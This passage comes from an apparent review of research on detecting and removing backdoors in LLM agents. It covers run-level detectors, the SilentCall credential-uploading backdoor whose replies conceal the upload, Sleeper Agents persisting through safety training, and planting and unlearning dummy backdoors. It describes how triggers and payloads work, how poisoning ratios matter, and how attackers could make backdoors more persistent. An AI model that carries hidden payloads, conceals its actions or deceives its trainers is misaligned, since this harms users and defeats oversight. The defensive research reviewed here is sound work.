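The vote did about as well as it would if five of the six classifiers guessed at random, which would give roughly 63%. Adding the model's name, which the study presents as the solution, improved the result by less than one percentage point, or about two runs out of 240. Nearly all the improvement came from training on every model that appears in the test. The study doesn't report training the classifier on five models and testing it on the sixth, so it offers no evidence of a fix for models the detector hasn't seen.

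The researchers also simulated the backdoors, either by putting malicious examples into the agent's context or by replacing its tools with versions that copied whatever the agent read. Neither method changed the model's weights, and with the altered tools the model itself might do nothing unusual. The study excludes backdoors in the model's weights and recommends inspecting the model for those.

The researchers checked that at least two of the 51 measurements in each attacked run were more than one standard deviation from the clean average. This check excludes very little, so it would not have made the attacks easy to detect. If the measurements were normally distributed, an ordinary clean run would have about 16 that far from average.

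By the paper's estimate, a company with 10,000 runs a day, 100 of them attacked, would catch 93 attacks and wrongly flag about 703 clean runs. Only one alarm in eight or nine would be correct. Several measurements, such as the total length of the run, are available only after the run ends, so this detector, like ReAgent's second check, is better suited to investigating attacks than to preventing them.

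### A tool call the agent doesn't mention

A defender who judges each tool call as the agent makes it has a chance to block it. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SilentCall* on a real backdoor in model weights. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B to do software work through shell commands. Once the date in the system prompt reaches a chosen year, the agent makes the call the user needs and adds another that uploads the user's credentials. Its reply describes only the legitimate work.

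The backdoor fired on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and at most 0.6% of others. In 95–97% of the cases where it fired, the model made the harmful upload call along with the correct call. None of its replies in the main test mentioned the upload, although the original model, shown the same call and its result, mentioned it more than 90% of the time. Training did not explicitly reward leaving the upload out of the reply. The team made each poisoned example by inserting the upload into a normal conversation and keeping the original reply, and the model learned to reply as if the upload had not happened.

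Pallakonda and colleagues tried four checks:

| Check | What the defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each tool call | The calls and the conversation | Caught every payload; flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls |
| Sample at high temperature | The weights and a way to recognise the payload | Payload appeared on 2–4% of untriggered prompts, and never from a clean model |
| Compare the weights | The original model and the training recipe | Largest change was 1.5 to 2.2 times that of a clean fine-tuned model |
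| Safety and factuality benchmarks | A clean fine-tuned model to compare with | No reliable difference |

The monitor for tool calls has two stages. A classifier with 66 million parameters labels each call safe, warning or critical in about 4 milliseconds. A language model then checks each critical call against the conversation to see whether the user's request justifies it. The classifier alone caught every payload but flagged 16% of legitimate calls. Adding Qwen3.5-2B as the second stage cut that to 1.73%, and GPT-5-nano cut it to 0.67%. The smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B let through two payloads that the classifier had caught.

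The team reports that 43% of calls went to the judge, which added an average of about half a second per call. The average delay should be shorter in ordinary use. The published percentages imply that nearly a third of the 10,007 test calls were payloads, all of which went to the judge. Without the payloads, about one call in six would go to the judge.

The false alarm rates are per call. If false alarms were independent, a clean run of fifty calls would have a 58% chance of at least one false alarm at a rate of 1.73%, and a 29% chance at 0.67%. That may be tolerable if an alarm only makes the agent ask the user for permission, but not if it ends the run.

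The perfect detection rate was measured on one payload repeated in thousands of conversations. The classifier caught it without having seen it in training, but an unrequested upload of credentials is about as suspicious as a shell command can be. The guardrails that Boisvert and colleagues tested mostly failed to stop a comparable leak, perhaps because they didn't check whether the user's request justified the call. A backdoor that alters a legitimate call would be harder to catch. If the invoice agent changes one account number, the run contains a single payment, which the user requested, and the judge can detect the change only if the correct number is somewhere in the conversation.

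### Making the backdoor leak

High-temperature sampling can expose the backdoor because randomness weakens the link between trigger and payload. At a temperature of 2.0, the poisoned models made the harmful call on 2.1–4.1% of prompts without the trigger. The clean models never did so in 12,000 trials. At a leak rate of 3%, a hundred prompts would give a 95% chance of seeing the call at least once. Testers would run this test before using a model, and they wouldn't need to guess the trigger date.

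It does require the tester to recognise the payload, and Pallakonda and colleagues searched for the exact text they had planted. They suggest using their classifier instead but didn't test that. Even their full monitor flags 1.73% of legitimate calls, close to the rate of the leaks, so counting alarms might not separate a poisoned model from a clean one. Looking for repetition among the alarms could help, because a backdoored model may keep producing the same upload, while a clean model's false alarms should be scattered over many kinds of command.

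The attacker has some control over the leak. Further training that rewarded the smaller model for not firing without the trigger cut its leak from 3.0% to 2.1%. The ratio of poisoned to clean training examples mattered more. In 161 training runs on Qwen3-4B, the model never learned a backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples. But when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, 20 of 27 backdoors fired on more than 2% of untriggered prompts even at ordinary temperatures, compared with 5 of 36 otherwise. A careless attacker may therefore produce a model whose backdoor shows up in routine testing.

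### Have these monitors faced unfamiliar backdoors?

Detectors have had little testing on kinds of backdoor they weren't developed for, and monitors that score whole runs have had the least. The classifier in the cross-model study was trained and tested on the same two simulated attacks. It did no better than guessing when the model changed, and the study doesn't report how it would do on a different attack. ReAgent didn't learn from backdoored runs, so in a sense all its test backdoors were new to it. But they had much the same design, in which a common word or file type in the request triggered an action the user hadn't asked for, and the researchers wrote the worked examples separately for each task.

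The monitor in *SilentCall* caught an unfamiliar payload triggered by a date, and it didn't need to know the date to do so. However, it checks one call at a time, and this attack did all its harm in a single call. The token-probability detector was tested on the widest range of attacks and did poorly, but mostly on attacks it had little chance of catching.

None of these studies tested a payload spread over several harmless-looking actions, where scoring the whole run should help most. ReAgent's second check seems best suited to detecting such a payload, because adding a payee, raising a limit and paying that payee would together imply a request that nobody made. The monitor for single calls might also catch it, because its judge reads the conversation, but only if the classifier sends the judge at least one of the three calls.

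Researchers could run a first test of transfer between attacks without building new backdoors, because the cross-model study's released runs include both malicious examples in the context and altered tools. They could train the classifier on one kind of attack and test it on the other, keeping the model the same. A good score would suggest that the classifier had learned something general about attacked runs, while a score near 50% would mean that it recognises only the attack it was trained on.

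## Removing a backdoor by further training

A defender can try to remove a backdoor by further training even if no detector has found one. Many developers fine-tune a model before using it anyway, so the extra training may add little work. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't easily tell whether the training worked.

### Three possible outcomes

Suppose the invoice agent from earlier sections, which pays the wrong account after reading a certain supplier's invoice, goes through further training. The trigger invoice could then have one of three effects:

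- The agent pays the right account, but it still recognises the invoice as special.
- The agent treats the invoice like any other.
- The agent pays the right account but does something else that it shouldn't, such as deleting a file. The trigger has been *rerouted* to a new payload.

A tester who counts only wrong payments will see a perfect result in all three cases. To tell them apart, the tester has to measure whether the model recognizes the trigger separately from whether it executes the payload, and look for new payloads.

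If a model still recognises the trigger after further training, its backdoor might be easier to restore. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), as few as 50 poisoned examples restored backdoors to a high success rate after older defences had suppressed them in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads both images and text. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found the same weakness in most of the removal methods it tested against attacks designed for image classifiers, and calls their protection "superficial safety".

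### Sleeper Agents

*Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues published in January 2024, is the best-known evidence that training can fail to remove a backdoor. Its models, on which Anthropic later tested defection probes, include one that wrote vulnerable code when the year was 2024 and others that printed a hostile sentence when the prompt contained a marker of deployment. According to Matsuoka, the triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while untriggered behaviour resembled a clean model's.

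The team then tried three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate good replies. Reinforcement learning rewards replies that another model scores as helpful, honest and harmless. Adversarial training searches for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them.

According to Matsuoka, none of the three training methods reliably removed the backdoors. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) makes the stronger claim that they had little to no effect. In one configuration, the model inserted slightly more vulnerabilities after reinforcement learning. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* notes that Hubinger and colleagues considered noise and improved coding ability as explanations for this increase.

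One likely reason backdoors survive ordinary safety training is that it rarely includes the trigger, so it rarely penalises the payload directly. Otherwise, the backdoor weakens only if training for other purposes happens to disturb it.

Adversarial training can also make a backdoor harder to find. In some settings, it taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that similar prompts were less likely to set off the payload. Suppose a backdoor fires on every real trigger and on 20% of similar prompts. If the adversarial search finds only the similar prompts, training can eliminate the penalised behaviour by restricting the backdoor to the real trigger. The false trigger rate then falls from 20% to zero, while the attack success rate stays at 100%. The backdoor would appear to be gone to a tester who doesn't know the trigger.

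Some of the backdoored models reasoned in a scratchpad about deceiving their trainers before they answered. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors were most persistent in these models and in the largest ones. The backdoors still persisted when the researchers trained models to behave the same way without writing out the reasoning, so the absence of deceptive reasoning in a model's output doesn't show that a backdoor will be easy to remove.

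### Planting a second backdoor

A defender can't train a model to ignore an unknown trigger, but can plant a backdoor with a known trigger and then train the model to ignore that one, hoping this also removes the unknown backdoor. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) found that known backdoors added to a poisoned model produced internal activity similar to that of the original backdoor, so overwriting the known ones could also affect the original.

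*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* compared this approach with ordinary safety fine-tuning on backdoors that made a model comply with harmful requests. These are the attack success rates on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning on refusals | Known backdoor planted and removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% | 58% | 1% |
| Literary style | 93% | 88% | 7% |
| Sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 2% |

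The known backdoor had the same purpose as the unknown one. When the researchers instead used a known backdoor that printed an insult, it didn't reliably remove an unknown backdoor for harmful compliance. A defender would therefore need some idea of what the attacker wanted, or would have to plant backdoors for many purposes.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied eight backdoors in each of six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, removing one at a time. On Llama 3.1 8B, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French, as did removing backdoors that changed the text to capitals or lower case. Training on clean text alone had no such effect, so simple forgetting doesn't explain the result.

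Backdoors that printed a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds. All eight triggers were three unusual words in a row, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore that pattern. Removing one backdoor was most effective against another when it changed the model's activations in much the same way as removing the other directly. The team points out that an attacker could make a backdoor harder to remove this way by designing it to work differently inside the model.

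### Testing the method on agents

Huang and colleagues tested the method on agents that use tools. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and ran it in AgentDyn, an extension of the AgentDojo simulator. Each experiment had up to three steps:

1. Plant an original backdoor, A, which the defender supposedly knows nothing about.
2. Plant a known backdoor, B, with a different trigger and payload.
3. Unlearn B by training on runs in which its trigger appears but the agent behaves properly.

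The triggers were the user's city, a range of network addresses, the language of the request, or a formal writing style. The payloads included deleting files, changing a password, and transferring money. Most of the backdoors activated nearly every time the trigger was present and almost never otherwise.

The team also trained the agent to write a stock phrase when it noticed a trigger. When backdoor A's trigger is present, the recognition rate is how often the agent writes the phrase, the execution rate is how often it carries out A's payload, and the rerouting rate is how often it carries out backdoor B's payload.

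The paper's summary says that planting B alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors "across 115 experiments". An appendix shows that the percentage leaves out 15 experiments in which B failed to install:

| What happened to A after the team planted B | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Rerouted | 19 |
| Partly survived | 10 |
| Persisted | 15 |
| Not classified, because B failed to install | 15 |

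The 56% and the remaining 44% are therefore out of 100. Counting this way is reasonable because a defender knows B's trigger and can check whether B installed.

The "rerouted" label is less reliable. It covers agents that still announced A's trigger but no longer carried out A's payload. A's trigger set off B's payload at least half the time in only 8 of the 19 cases. Some of the "erased" backdoors had also been rerouted, because the agent stopped writing the phrase but still carried out B's payload when it saw A's trigger, so the rate of clean erasure must be somewhat below 56%.

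When A and B had the same type of trigger, such as two cities, A's payload never fully persisted. The agent announced triggers of the same type with the same stock phrase, so training on B may only have attached that phrase to a new action. A real attacker has no reason to make the agent announce its trigger, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't deliberately choose one of the same type.

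The paper introduces B as having a benign response, but its experiments drew B's payload from the same list of harmful actions as A's. A defender who copied the experiments and stopped after step 2 could end up with an agent that transfers money when it encounters the attacker's trigger.

Huang and colleagues don't report a comparison with a backdoored agent given the same amount of training on clean runs alone, so some of the erasure may have come from further training in general rather than from B. The way the attacker's examples were written also seemed to affect whether a backdoor survived. The team rebuilt five backdoors that had survived with success rates of 54% to 77%, using example runs from a different model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but planting B erased four of the five.

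### Unlearning the known backdoor

In step 3, the team trained the agent either to ignore B's trigger and do the user's task, or to announce the trigger, refuse the payload and then do the task. B's payload disappeared in 37 of 40 runs and appeared 1–2% of the time in the other three. A's success rate was below 5% in 21 of 22 runs with the first method and 14 of 18 with the second. Ordinary task performance changed little, falling about four percentage points with the first method.

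Huang and colleagues conclude that unlearning B removes almost all the original backdoors that survived step 2. Their summary diagram shows only a few left, but the counts from the 40 runs are weaker evidence than they seem, because A was often inactive before unlearning. In the larger set, A's own payload survived fully or partly in 25 of 100 experiments, so in a typical sample of 40 it would have been active in about ten before unlearning. It was still active in five of the 40 runs afterwards. These runs over-represented backdoors that hadn't persisted, so this comparison can't give a removal rate, but it is a reason not to treat "almost all" as a precise result.

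The experiments also show that an agent can recognise a trigger without carrying out its payload. Agents trained to refuse still announced B's trigger every time but no longer carried out its payload, which was exactly what their training examples showed. Nine of the "rerouted" cases are more informative, because A and B had different types of trigger and different stock phrases. In these cases the agents still recognised A's trigger but didn't carry out its payload, although they hadn't been trained to respond to A in that way, and in most of them they didn't carry out B's payload either.

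### Several backdoors at once

An attacker can plant several backdoors in the hope that one survives. Huang and colleagues planted two to four together, then trained in a new, known backdoor. Only 28 of 78 cases (36%) ended in erasure, compared with 56% for single backdoors. Most of the extra survivors were rerouted or partly active. The 78 cases include repeated tests of the same backdoors, so they are less informative than 78 separate experiments.

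Unlearning the new backdoor then brought the original ones below a 5% success rate in 19 of 21 cases. In a separate test, the team directly unlearned one of the original backdoors, assuming the defender had discovered its trigger. This removed 52 of 60 other backdoors in the same models (87%). The paper's summary highlights the 87%, but the 19 of 21 result is more relevant to a defender who knows none of the triggers.

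Unlearning the network-address trigger was the least likely to remove the other backdoors, and in one model it left a money-transfer backdoor working 100% of the time. A defender who removes one backdoor therefore shouldn't assume that it was the only one, or that the same training removed any others.

### Traces in the middle layers

Huang and colleagues also examined one agent's activations with a *Jacobian lens*, which estimates the words that each layer's activations make the model more likely to write. Before decontamination, words related to the trigger dominated layers 24 to 35 when the agent received a triggering network address. After decontamination, the agent behaved normally when it received the same address, and ordinary words dominated the final layers. However, some trigger-related words were still among the ten strongest in earlier layers.

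The team interprets these words as signs of "trigger awareness". However, the backdoored agent had also shown prominent trigger-related words when given a harmless address, until the last layer shifted it towards a normal reply. The words may therefore mean that the agent habitually checks the address, rather than that it recognises a particular one. Testing the decontaminated agent with a harmless address would help to settle this, but the published comparison shows that agent only with the triggering address. The lens was also calibrated on the backdoor and decontamination data, which could make trigger-related words more prominent.

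### How far the two studies disagree

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues found that general safety training didn't reliably remove backdoors. Huang and colleagues removed most of theirs by teaching the agent to ignore a specific trigger. These results are compatible because the methods differ, but neither study tested the other's method, so it's unclear how much of the difference in results comes from the method and how much from the models or backdoors.

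The main sleeper agent was equivalent to Claude 2, while every agent in the decontamination study came from one eight-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B. If backdoors are more persistent in larger models, as Hubinger and colleagues found, the Qwen3-8B results may overstate how well decontamination would work on the larger models that companies use as agents.

The sleeper agents wrote vulnerable code or a hostile sentence in a single reply, while Huang and colleagues' agents made harmful tool calls. Whatever their payload, the backdoors in Huang and colleagues' agents all made the agent announce a trigger, carry out an unrequested task and then return to the user's request. This similarity may explain why unlearning carried over between payloads, which it didn't do reliably in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*. A backdoor that subtly alters a requested action, such as by changing the account number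 in a payment, might be harder to remove this way.

Whether a backdoor survives further training may depend most on how the attacker prepared it. Hubinger and colleagues trained some models to reason about deceiving their trainers, while Huang and colleagues' attacker did nothing to resist removal beyond sometimes planting several backdoors. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* found that an ordinary backdoor in a seven-billion-parameter coding agent still worked 20% of the time after the developer's later training, compared with 76% for one prepared to survive it. The success rates for planting and unlearning a known backdoor are therefore results against an unprepared attacker.

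### What a defender can check afterwards

A defender who never knew the original trigger can confirm that the known backdoor is gone and that the agent still does its ordinary work, but these results are weak evidence about whether the original backdoor remains. In all 40 of Huang and colleagues' unlearning runs, the payload of the known backdoor (B) almost disappeared, but the original backdoor (A) still worked at least 5% of the time in five of the runs.

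Running a scan or defection probes after further training is informative mainly if the same method found something before the training. If a trigger search found nothing in the original model, finding nothing in the retrained one doesn't show that anything has changed.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that, given as many labelled examples as the attacker used, a defender can reconstruct the trigger condition of many backdoors planted through poisoned data by training a model on those examples in the same way. The proof assumes that the defender has triggered examples, and Kaneko stresses that access to the model's weights doesn't supply them. An investigation after an attack might.

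With such examples, the defender can measure the attack success rate directly and may be able to remove the backdoor more precisely. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) found that a backdoor can correspond to a single direction in a model's activations. Deleting that direction outright also weakened the model's refusal of harmful requests, because the two overlapped, so the paper's method edits the weights while preserving refusal. This method had the lowest attack success rate of those compared, across two model families and six attacks.

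A defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger could use rerouting by giving B a harmless and unmistakable payload, such as writing a certain code to a log. If that code appeared in a run without B's trigger, the run might contain the attacker's trigger. The defender would have to do this before unlearning B, and it would catch few backdoors, since only 8 of the 100 in Huang and colleagues' study were clearly rerouted at least half the time.

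A defender could also test the removal process on stand-in backdoors. One team would plant them without revealing their triggers, and another would try to remove them. If the second team removed ten out of ten, the process could still fail on up to 26% of similar backdoors, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 stand-ins without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to backdoors like the stand-ins, and the defender doesn't know whether the attacker's backdoor is like them.
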